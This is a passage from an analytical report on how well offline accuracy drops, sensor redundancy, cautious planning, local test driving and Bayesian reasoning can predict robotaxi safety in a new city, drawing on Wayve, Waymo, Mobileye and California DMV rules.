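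Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model, with a human supervisor, drove for more than 10,000 hours across 90 cities in 90 days without retraining. By February 2026, Wayve (2026) claimed to have driven "zero-shot" in over 500 cities, but the company uses the term more loosely than researchers do. It had no earlier data from only 14% of the first 90 cities, or about 13. It had a little data from carmakers or other partners for another 47%, and its test fleet had already driven in most of the rest.

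These tests show that the software can cope with very varied streets under supervision, but not how safely it would drive alone, because Wayve's account gives no rate of crashes or supervisor interventions. The tests averaged about 110 hours per city, which at 20 miles per hour is 2,200 miles, less than 1% of the distance that human drivers in Waymo's cities cover between injury crashes.

Wayve's other published results have the same limitation. After training on 500 hours of US driving, its software was "approaching UK-equivalent performance", according to a company release in Automotive World. That wording implies it had performed worse in the US before. EVMagz reports a gain of up to 275% in Japan but no starting point. If the measure were miles between interventions, the gain could be from 10 miles to 37.5, or from 1,000 to 3,750. Wayve's London service with Uber still uses a safety driver,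 and Futurum's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London’s Roads* lists the date and conditions for removing the driver as open questions.

### Adjusting an offline drop for the map

If a car drives without a stored map, as Wayve's does, an accuracy drop measured without one needs no adjustment. If the car uses a map, the same drop overstates the risk to the extent that it comes from leaving the road, choosing the wrong lane or missing a permanent sign. This holds only if the map is current and the software has learned to use it on streets like those in the new city. Any part of the drop that comes from missed pedestrians or misread signals needs little or no adjustment.

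The map adds risk when the planner treats an empty space on it as proof that the real space is free, or follows mapped lanes that no longer exist. An operator could measure both the map's benefit and this risk by scoring its software on the same local recordings with no map, with the current map, and with a copy that has items moved or deleted. Comparing the first two scores would show how much of the accuracy drop the map corrects, and comparing the last two would show how much the software depends on the map being right. This test would have missed the Phoenix fault unless the recordings included a pullover next to a pole and the operator checked whether the planned path hit the pole.

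## Redundant sensors and cautious planning

A stored map contains no pedestrians, so the car has to detect them live. If one sensor misses a pedestrian, another sensor, a cautious planner or the fallback may still prevent a crash. These protections justify giving less weight to a zero-shot score only to the extent that they still work in the situations where the detector fails.

### How cameras, lidar and radar cover one another

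Cameras record colour and texture, which the car needs to read traffic lights and signs, but they don't measure distance directly and work poorly in low sun or bad weather. Lidar supplies its own light and times the reflection, so it measures distance accurately even at night, but snow and fog degrade it, according to *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021). Bad weather affects radar least. *Roadmap on Signal Processing for Next Generation Measurement Systems* (2021) reports that radar measures distance and closing speed accurately, but its sideways and vertical accuracy is about ten times worse than that of cameras and lidar. At 80 metres, an error of one degree moves an object 1.4 metres to the side, which can be enough to confuse a car parked at the kerb with one blocking the lane.

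If a pedestrian in dark clothes crosses an unlit street, the cameras may miss her, but the lidar still returns a cluster of points the size of a person. A drop measured with cameras alone, such as the 38% loss of mAP that Qian and colleagues found in Boston, therefore probably overstates how many more pedestrians a car using all its sensors would miss. But lidar detectors also lose accuracy in new places, so in a new city they may catch fewer of the pedestrians the cameras miss.

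The benefit also depends on how the car combines its sensors. Suppose two channels each miss a real object in one case in 1,000 and report a phantom object at the same rate. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses a real object only when both channels do, but it brakes for phantoms about twice as often as with one channel. If it brakes only when both agree, it rarely brakes for a phantom but misses real objects about twice as often.

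### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

If either channel can make the car brake, the dangerous case is a joint miss, in which both channels overlook the same object. It is tempting to multiply the two miss rates, but this is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one channel makes a miss by the other no more likely. A simple model of common-cause failure splits each channel's misses into those with a shared cause, which always affect both channels, and those that happen independently:

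joint miss rate = s × m + ((1 − s) × m)²,

where m is the miss rate of each channel and s is the share of its misses that have a common cause. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Each channel misses | Share with a common cause | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home city, independent misses | 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Home city, some shared causes | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
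| New city, same share | 1 in 500 | 10% | about 1 in 4,900 |
| New city, larger share | 1 in 500 | 30% | about 1 in 1,700 |

If only 10% of misses in the home city have a shared cause, joint misses are about a hundred times as common as they would be if the two channels failed independently. If each channel's miss rate then doubles in the new city and the shared part rises to 30%, joint misses become about six times as common as in the home city. An engineer who scores each channel separately sees only the doubling, so in this example the offline drop understates the increase in danger. The car still misses far fewer objects than either channel would alone.

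Both sensor channels can fail together more often in a new city for several reasons. In a city with narrow streets, parked vans hide people from every sensor at once. Heavy snow can affect both cameras and lidar. If both channels learned from recordings made in the home city, neither may recognise a local kind of vehicle. A map error can also make both fail if each uses the map to decide where obstacles matter.

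Other shared causes of sensor error come from the car itself and can occur in any city. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software faults can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it. A calibration fault, which is an error in the car's record of where a sensor sits or points, makes objects appear in the wrong place while each sensor still seems to work properly. These faults are not necessarily more common in a new city, but a second sensor may not protect against them there either.

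### How often errors coincide

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic varied the training data, design and starting values of neural networks that classify small images, then measured how much the networks' errors overlapped. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60, where 1 would mean that the networks always failed together.

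For two channels with the same miss rate m, a correlation r gives

joint miss rate = m² + r × m × (1 − m).

With m at 1 in 1,000 and r at 0.60, both channels miss about 1 object in 1,700. The second network would catch only about 40% of what the first one misses, compared with 99.9% if their misses were independent. When misses are rare, r nearly equals the shared part s in the invented example, so 0.60 is far worse than the 10% or 30% assumed there.

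The researchers also gave the networks different views of three-dimensional handwritten digits, to imitate different sensors. This lowered the correlation between their errors more than varying the networks did, but not enough to reduce the test data needed by as much as independent channels would. They could also train the networks to have uncorrelated errors, but this made each network less accurate.

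The figure of 0.60 shows that training two networks separately is not enough to make their errors independent. It is not an estimate for a real car, because Gottschalk and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and a robotaxi's lidar and cameras differ much more than two views of a digit.

An operator could measure the overlap on its own recordings by running the camera channel and the lidar-and-radar channel separately and counting the labelled objects that both miss. If both channels miss 1 object in 10,000, a set of 100,000 labelled objects would contain about ten joint misses, enough to notice a sixfold rise in a new city. But the count would leave out any object that the labellers also missed.

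### Developers' arguments for separate channels

Mobileye, which develops driving software and sensors, has argued since 2017 that separate channels make a car both safer and easier to test. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua propose three subsystems based on different technologies, with the majority deciding whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p of a dangerous miss, and the same limit for a dangerous phantom, then

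probability of a dangerous error by the majority ≤ 6 × c × p².

The factor c is an upper limit on how many times more often two subsystems fail together than they would if they were independent. If c is 1, a target of one dangerous error per billion hours allows each subsystem one error of each kind about every 77,000 hours. The company could then test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings instead of testing the whole system on a billion hours.

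The saving depends on c staying small. In the invented example, c is about 100 in the home city and 150 in the new one. It also grows as the channels improve, because c is roughly s divided by m. If engineers cut each channel's miss rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 but 10% of misses still share a cause, joint misses become only ten times rarer rather than a hundred times. With the same 10% overlap, Mobileye's formula would allow about one dangerous error every 130,000 hours instead of one every billion hours. Measuring joint errors directly to show that they are rare enough to meet the target would take about as much data as testing the whole system, which the method was meant to avoid.

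Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect a small c. Radar works well in bad weather but may report irrelevant metal objects, which are unlikely to confuse a camera. They concede that fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but expect the errors to differ, with the camera missing real objects and the lidar reporting false ones caused by particles in the air. They also expect a degraded sensor to flag high speed as dangerous, so that the car slows down in fog. These are good reasons to expect less overlap in errors than between two similar networks, but they are not measurements and don't cover an object hidden from every sensor.

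Mobileye later described a design with two channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. Each channel builds a complete model of the car's surroundings, and Mobileye tested each in cars that did not use the other. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (Mobileye, 2020) contrasts this design with sensor fusion, the common practice of combining data from all sensors into one model. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the channels to an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. According to *True Redundancy*, a car can keep driving safely on one channel if the other fails, while a car with early fusion would have to stop.

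Separate channels do remove some shared causes of failure, such as a fault in the software that merges the sensor data. The phone comparison is weaker for a new city, because both channels must process the same unfamiliar street at once, and two phones are rarely given the same unfamiliar task at the same moment. The comparison also leaves out that fusion may detect a pedestrian from a faint camera image and a few lidar points when neither channel would report one alone.

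### A following distance that tolerates errors

Even when the sensors make an error, a planner that keeps its distance can prevent a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out a rule for this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It assumes that the car in front may brake hard at any moment and that the robotaxi may be accelerating when this happens. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² / (2 × b) − v_f² / (2 × B),

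or zero if the result is negative, where

- d is the distance between the robotaxi's front and the other car's rear, in metres;
- v_r is the speed of the robotaxi, which is the rear car;
- v_f is the speed of the car in front;
- ρ is the robotaxi's response time;
- a is the most it may accelerate during that time;
- b is the least it will brake afterwards;
- B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

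The first two terms are the distance the robotaxi covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the other car's braking distance. If the gap becomes too small, the robotaxi must brake at a rate of at least b once the response time has passed.

Suppose a robotaxi follows another car, both at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). The robotaxi accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 22.9 metres. If the robotaxi overestimates the other car's speed by 2 m/s, the rule gives 19.2 metres, so the robotaxi may follow 3.7 metres too closely.

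This error alone does not cause a crash. If the other driver brakes at 8 m/s² while the robotaxi accelerates for half a second and then brakes at only 4 m/s², the robotaxi hits the stopped car at about 20 km/h. If it holds its speed during that half second instead, it needs 19.0 metres to stop and just avoids the car. If it accelerates but then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs less than 14 metres. Because the rule uses worst-case values for several things at once, a moderate error in one of them usually still leaves enough distance to stop.

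Small sideways errors can matter more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² at once, but if it is 5 metres to the side, the car doesn't need to brake hard. A sideways error of about 3% of the distance is enough for the sensors to confuse the two cases.

The rule does not help with an object that the robotaxi has not detected, because the planner cannot calculate the gap to it. At 50 km/h the robotaxi should keep 35 metres from a stopped car, but it will keep its speed until one of its sensors detects that car. The rule helps with what Hoss and colleagues call state uncertainty, such as a wrong speed, but not with existence uncertainty, which concerns whether an object is there at all. A planner can therefore compensate for the part of an offline accuracy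 drop caused by slightly wrong positions and speeds, but not for the part caused by complete misses.

RSS covers some objects that are hidden from the car's sensors. At a junction where a building blocks the view, the car has to approach slowly enough to cope with a hidden vehicle travelling at a reasonable speed. This works because the software can identify which areas are hidden. It doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian in plain view, because the software treats that space as empty.

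*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) studied the rule with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of test drives. It covers cars travelling in the same direction and cars approaching each other head-on. Such a proof holds only if the measurements and the assumptions about other drivers are correct, and both can be less accurate in a new city. For example, a robotaxi that follows the rule can still crash if drivers there come out of side streets faster than the rule assumes.

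More cautious assumptions would help, but they slow traffic. If the robotaxi assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, the gap at 50 km/h would grow from 22.9 to 35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to help set the assumed values. In a city where drivers readily cut in, other cars would also soon fill a 35-metre gap, and the robotaxi would have to keep dropping back.

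### When a car should stop but doesn't

A fallback can protect passengers even when the car doesn't understand what is in front of it. If hay bales block the road, the car only needs to know that it cannot drive through them. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) used the CARLA driving simulator to test whether driving models behave this way. It compared 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained a familiar situation and the other an unfamiliar version of it, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian.

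The success rate of seven learned driving models fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms from familiar to unfamiliar routes. TransFuser++, which uses both cameras and lidar, succeeded on 78.5% of the familiar routes and 61.1% of the unfamiliar ones. A rule-based driver with perfect information, which the researchers extended to handle the new situations, succeeded on 95.3%, so nearly all of the routes were passable.

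The four strongest models did worst when they had to do something unusual, such as wait at a blocked road or stay behind people walking in the lane. Their combined score for success and driving quality fell by an average of 53.6% there. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that the models tended to continue along the lane instead of stopping or waiting. The score fell by only 7.2% when the models had to slow down or stop for something that merely looked unfamiliar, so they could drive cautiously in some situations.

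Better detection would not have prevented all of these failures. In one case, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed, and it hit the vehicle. The planner PlanT 2.0 received the true position of every object, yet its score on fully blocked roads fell by 69.5%. A system can therefore score well on detection and still be dangerous if its planner has never learned to stop for a blocked road.

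The results also show that redundant sensors offer less protection if one network interprets them all and has learned to respond only to familiar kinds of obstacle. TransFuser++ drove into obstacles that its lidar had clearly registered, because its network did not detect an object from the lidar points. It also failed when a wall printed with a picture of a road blocked the way, although lidar can measure the distance to a wall regardless of the picture.

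Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that these results apply directly to real roads. Their test also changed objects and situations rather than cities. A robotaxi may have a separate safety check that stops it for any solid object in its path, regardless of its main network's output. These failures probably overstate the danger for such a car, as long as the check detects the object independently of that network.

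### Fewer completed trips and gentler collisions

Caution can also make a model look worse than it is if the score counts only completed trips. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), Huang, Sheng and colleagues trained driving policies by trial and error in one simulated town and tested them in four others. During training, their own method used vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to judge how risky a scene was. The policy then drove without those models. The table gives averages for the four unfamiliar towns, with the collision column calculated from the published results for each town.

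| Method | Trips that reached the destination | Collisions per 100 trips | Average speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 14.3% | about 33 | 10.8 km/h |
| VLM-RL | 6.8% | about 22 | 11.0 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 5.8% | about 29 | 4.9 km/h |

DriveVLM-RL completed the fewest trips, but it collided at less than half the speed of the other methods. Another method had the fewest collisions, and a third completed the most trips. So a drop in completed trips in a new city doesn't show how much more severe the crashes there would be.

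Huang and colleagues credit the lower impact speeds to what the policy learned about risk in training. The policy also drove about 9% slower on average in the four towns, too small a difference to fully explain the lower impact speeds. In the training town, DriveVLM-RL had both the highest success rate (57%) and the lowest impact speed, so gentler driving does not necessarily mean fewer completed trips. The evidence is limited to three training runs per method, and the policies received the simulator's true labels for the road and the objects on it, so the experiment did not test detection.

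A car can avoid collisions by hardly moving. On the test routes in the training town, a method called VLM-RM had no collisions, but it averaged 0.08 km/h and never reached a destination. A milder version of this problem can arise when a robotaxi is often unsure in a new city and stops each time.

### The San Francisco power outage

Many robotaxis hesitated at once during a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

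In its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves.

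Suppose 20 remote workers each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car has to wait. If an outage raises that to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait five minutes for an answer. This is a common-cause failure of the fallback itself, because a team large enough to handle separate requests is too small when one event makes many cars request help at once.

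Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so remote workers might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car without accounting for the others.

Requesting confirmation before crossing a dark junction was probably the safer choice for each car, but together the stopped cars blocked streets that emergency vehicles might have needed. Stopping also carries some crash risk, since another driver can run into a stationary car.

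Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should mean fewer blocked roads, but it also removes some of the checks. Whether it raises the crash risk depends on how often the checks had prevented mistakes. Waymo's account doesn't include that figure, the number of cars that stalled, or how long they stalled.

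Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should require proof that it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out many traffic signals at once and block roads, and emergency vehicles would need the streets even more urgently.

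A detection score would not have predicted the trouble in San Francisco, because a car can correctly detect that a traffic light is dark and still need help deciding when to go. But a drop in detection or forecasting accuracy could cause a similar problem in a new city if it makes the software uncertain more often. Suppose a fleet that normally needs remote help once every 100 miles needs it every 10 miles in the new city. Its crash rate might not change, but without more remote staff, its cars would stand in the road waiting for help.

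## Local testing before a driverless launch and how much it can prove

An operator can find out how often its cars hesitate or need help in a new city by driving them there before it carries passengers. Waymo does this in stages, most recently in Denver. This testing can reveal many problems that an accuracy score on recorded drives misses, but the cars don't drive enough miles to show that serious crashes will be rare.

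### The launch in Denver

*No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported on July 8, 2026, that Waymo would begin driverless rides in Denver within weeks, ten months after it launched in the city. According to Hindustan Times, the company had spent months mapping roads, training the driving system, building local teams and speaking with residents. The first driverless rides were for employees only, in neighbourhoods such as RiNo, Baker and Cherry Creek. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported on September 2 that Waymo was gradually opening the service to the public, so the employee-only stage had lasted less than eight weeks.

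Waymo followed the same order in San Diego. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* describes tests with a safety driver starting in early 2026, then rides for employees, then rides for the public.

Waymo's Denver launch involved new weather and a new vehicle as well as a new city. Waymo notes that the cities in its crash comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so its safety record there provides almost no evidence about driving in snow. The employee-only rides in Denver took place in summer, so they didn't add any. Denver's first riders also got a new vehicle, the Ojai, with Waymo's sixth-generation driving system. A drop in offline accuracy between older cars in Phoenix and Ojais in Denver would therefore mix the effects of city, weather and equipment. Waymo also introduced the Ojai in Phoenix, so it could isolate the effect of the city by comparing Ojais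 in dry weather in both places.

### What each stage can find

| Stage | What it can find that an offline score cannot | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Missing road edges, unusual lanes, local traffic rules | Changes made after the survey |
| Driving with a specialist at the wheel | How local drivers react to the car | Rare events, and what the car would have done without the specialist |
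| Comparison with earlier cities | Whether hard braking or takeovers are more common than before | Faults that all the cities share |
| Simulation on local recordings | Whether a planned manoeuvre would end in a collision | Local behaviour that the simulator does not reproduce |
| Employee-only rides | Bad pullovers, stuck cars and slow remote help when nobody can take the wheel | Rare events, and weather in other seasons |
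| Gradual public access | Problems at busy pickup spots, at night and at large events | Failures that appear only with a large fleet |

Evidence from driving with a specialist is hard to interpret. If the specialist brakes because the car seems not to have detected a cyclist, the car might still have braked by itself half a second later. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, similarly point out that a safe outcome after an automatic safety monitor brakes does not prove that braking was necessary.

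To find out what would have happened without the intervention, engineers have to simulate it. Waymo calls one version of this a simulated deployment. In an early example, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reconstructed the car's likely path and modelled how other road users might have responded. Those responses are the least certain part in a new city, because the simulator may assume that people there drive as they do in the old one.

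Offline scores draw on many more observations than test drives do. Suppose the camera detector misses 200 of 20,000 labelled cyclists in recordings from the new city, compared with 100 of 20,000 at home. That difference is far too large to be chance. On a test drive, lidar might detect nearly all the cyclists that the cameras missed, so the specialist would notice nothing. The operator would learn only from the offline score that the camera detector, one of its protections, was weaker in the new city.

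Engineers can also score every new software version on the same recordings. Driving 25,000 miles again would take 25 cars ten days at 100 miles a day each, and the traffic would be different.

### Waymo's safety framework and safety case

Waymo uses what it calls a safety framework to decide whether a software version is ready. It tests each candidate with methods that cover the vehicle, its driving and the surrounding operations, and compares the results with acceptance criteria. Waymo also uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the whole system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case is also used to check independently whether the framework is appropriate.

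Some of these tests don't require waiting for rare events. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one driver with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. Waymo had long driven in the Phoenix area, which includes Chandler, so the result is little evidence of how the software would perform in Denver. But an operator could repeat the exercise with fatal crashes from the new city, which would test the software on events that a few months of test driving almost never include.

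Waymo said in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it would enter new environments when its safety methods supported a finding that its cars were ready, and that after launch it would monitor whether the cars met the standards used to approve them. Waymo now argues that its crash record in existing cities supports this approval process, and so gives confidence that the process will produce similar results in new areas.

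This argument about the process is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily check it. Waymo doesn't give its acceptance criteria on its safety page or say there whether they include detection accuracy in the new city. The record also covers only cities that Waymo chose to enter, so it can't show whether the process would reject a city where the cars weren't ready.

### What California requires for a new area

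California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. To get a first permit, an operator of ordinary-sized robotaxis must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

An operator that already has a permit needs approval for an amendment before it serves a new geographic area. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must

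- test for at least 25,000 autonomous miles on public roads throughout the intended operational design domain;
- describe an updated safety case, supported by data from road tests or simulation;
- name the conditions, such as snow or fog, in which the cars cannot operate reliably;
- notify the local authorities in writing.

The article doesn't specify how many of the 25,000 miles must be in the new city if the intended domain also includes older areas. Robotaxi companies can't count miles driven in other states toward the total, so a company can use its Phoenix record only as part of its safety case. Heavy-truck companies can drive up to 200,000 of their 250,000 miles in other states if they submit the reports that California requires.

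A permit area can also be much larger than a city. In November 2025, under the earlier rules, the DMV approved Waymo for the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California at once, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. This approval came before the San Diego tests of 2026, and Waymo still needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers there. The commission's separate requirements remain unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

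Article 3.8 doesn't require detection or forecasting scores for the new area. The California DMV calls its rules the most comprehensive in the nation, so other states probably don't require such scores either. The DMV can request more information, and a company could include accuracy by city in its safety case. But the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies need only describe how their evidence supports the case, because the full evidence may be long and highly technical. The DMV also decided not to set a single safety standard.

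Companies used to tell the DMV about every disengagement, meaning every time the car left autonomous mode, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. The DMV concluded that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety and replaced them with reports of system failures. An offline accuracy drop has a similar weakness, so if the DMV ever asked for accuracy by city, it would need to specify which errors count.

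### How many miles without a crash would be enough

Suppose a fleet has r crashes of some kind per million miles. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of driving m million miles without one is

P(no crash) = e^(−r × m).

This chance falls to 5% when r × m is about 3. After m million miles without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/m crashes per million miles. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash.

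| Miles without a crash | 95% upper limit, per million miles |
|---|---|
| 25,000 (California's minimum for a new area) | 120 |
| 50,000 (each phase for a first permit) | 60 |
| 800,000 | 3.8 |
| 15 million | 0.2 |

Across Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes and 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To show lower rates from local driving alone, an operator would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash and 15 million without a serious-injury crash. California's 25,000 miles are about 3% of the first distance and 0.2% of the second. A fleet with ten times the human rate of injury crashes would still have a 39% chance of driving 25,000 miles without one.

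The 25,000 test miles are much more likely to reveal frequent problems than rare ones. If a car gets stuck once every 10,000 miles on average, there is a 92% chance it will get stuck at least once during the test. If it gets stuck only once every 100,000 miles, the chance is 22%.

A robotaxi company also needs fewer miles to prove that it is safer than local drivers if those drivers crash more often. In San Francisco, where human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about 450,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough. In Phoenix, where the rate is 1.95, it would take 1.5 million.

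A safe fleet can also fail the test by bad luck, since other drivers cause crashes too. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet that matched this rate would have a 41% chance of at least one injury crash in 800,000 miles. After one crash, the upper limit becomes about 4.7 divided by the miles driven, so the fleet would need about 1.25 million miles in total to pass.

Metzger gives no test mileage for Denver. If 30 cars drove 80 miles a day for 300 days, they would cover 720,000 miles, close to the distance needed to assess the injury-crash rate. However, a specialist would have been at the wheel and might have prevented some crashes. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day without a specialist would cover 280,000 miles in eight weeks. Even if none had an injury crash, the upper limit on their injury-crash rate would be about 11 per million miles, nearly three times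 the human rate.

No realistic amount of local testing before a public launch can show that the rate of serious injuries is low. Waymo had driven 8.6 million rider-only miles in Atlanta by the end of June 2026 without a serious-injury crash, but that record is still consistent with a rate as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the local human rate of 0.22.

### Using an offline drop to choose where to test

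With so few test miles available, it matters where the cars drive them. The drop in offline accuracy can help the operator choose if it is broken down by situation instead of reduced to one score for the whole city. Engineers could score the same software on recordings from both cities, separately for junction types, vehicle types and manoeuvres, and send the test cars to the situations where the score falls most. Salako and Muhammad call such a subset of driving conditions an operational slice, for example signalised city junctions in dry daylight at 10 to 15 metres per second.

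Suppose the detector does much worse at junctions where trams cross the road, and the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 500 miles driven there. These junctions account for 1% of normal driving. If the cars drive 25,000 miles along ordinary routes, they spend 250 miles at these junctions and have a 39% chance of making the mistake at least once. If the operator instead spends 2,500 of the 25,000 miles there, the chance rises to 99%.

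The operator then has to correct for visiting the junctions so often:

overall rate = Σ (share of normal driving × rate in that situation).

For the tram junctions, this is 1% × 1/500, or one dangerous mistake per 50,000 miles of normal driving. Without the correction, the test would overstate this risk by a factor of about ten. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a related method for machine-learning components. It estimates a separate failure probability for each situation instead of one average, and updates each estimate as evidence arrives.

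Choosing where to test is probably the best use of an offline accuracy drop before a launch, because nobody has to convert the drop into a crash rate. If the drop is harmless, the operator has only driven some test miles at the wrong junctions. But the offline test set contains only situations that someone recorded and labelled. Part of the test fleet should therefore drive ordinary routes, because sending every car to places with a large drop would make the operator less likely to find a problem such as the Phoenix pole, which the software detected but misjudged.

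### Carrying evidence over from earlier cities

The operator also has evidence from other cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million rider-only miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. That record should count when assessing a launch in Denver, though it would be risky to assume that all of it applies there.

Bayesian inference is a standard way to combine old and new evidence. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible crash rate, then updates these probabilities after each stretch of driving. The assessor has to choose the complete set of starting probabilities, called the prior, and a choice that looks harmless can make the assessor overconfident.

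Strigini, Zhao, Bishop, Povyakalo and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this risk. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to self-driving cars because road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing.

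A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the crash rate in the new city is no higher than g, the rate in earlier cities. The aim is to show that it is no higher than b, the human rate. The least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly g and the rest on a rate just above b, because a fleet that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to distinguish from a safe one. After m million miles without a crash,

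confidence that the rate is at most b = θ × e^(−g × m) / (θ × e^(−g × m) + (1 − θ) × e^(−b × m)).

The table shows how many crash-free miles it takes to reach 95% confidence. For injury crashes, g is 0.7 and b is 3.8 per million miles. For serious-injury crashes, g is 0.01 and b is 0.2.

| Confidence before local driving (θ) | Miles without an injury crash | Miles without a serious-injury crash |
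|---|---|---|
| 50% | 950,000 | 15.5 million |
| 80% | 500,000 | 8.2 million |
| 90% | 240,000 | 3.9 million |
| 95% | none | none |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about a quarter as many local miles as one who starts with 50%. But the 25,000 miles that California requires would raise confidence about injury crashes only from 90% to 90.7%. Nearly all the confidence at launch therefore comes from the belief that the cars will be as safe in the new city as in the earlier ones.

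Research on conservative inference makes similar assumptions explicit. A 2018 paper by Zhao, Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini and others, cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), used the operating experience of previous similar systems. Salako and Muhammad describe later work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on cars that change over time. That work carries over evidence from before a change by assuming that the change made the car safer. The corresponding assumption is harder to justify for a move to a new city, which, unlike a software update, isn't meant to improve the car.

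The 271 million miles are also less helpful than they seem, because predicting safety in a new city depends on how much the crash rate varies between cities. Waymo publishes separate rates for five cities, and its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all of them. If the cars would do worse than human drivers in 45% of US cities, they would still do better in all five of five randomly chosen cities 5% of the time. By the same reasoning as for crash-free miles, good results in five cities therefore rule out only a share above 45%. Lowering that limit to 10% would take good results in 29 cities.

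That calculation ignores how large Waymo's margin is, which makes it too pessimistic. If human drivers in the new city crash about as often as in the earlier ones, Waymo's crash rate there would have to be more than five times its rate in the earlier cities to exceed theirs. The calculation also treats the cities as a random sample, which makes it too optimistic, because operators may well start with easier ones. Denver's snow, for example, is a condition that the earlier cities could not test.

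Bishop and colleagues deal with the remaining doubt by limiting how much the fleet drives at first. In their method, which Salako and Muhammad summarise, the operator predicts crash-free driving only for a limited distance ahead and expands as evidence builds up. Suppose 20 cars each drive 100 miles a day for a month, or 60,000 miles. If they had five times the human rate of injury crashes, they would have about one that month, whereas 1,000 cars would have about 57. If the first month goes well and the operator doubles the fleet each month, the cars will have driven 900,000 miles after four months. If they have had no injury crashes by then, that is enough to show that their injury-crash rate is below the human rate of 3.8 per million miles.

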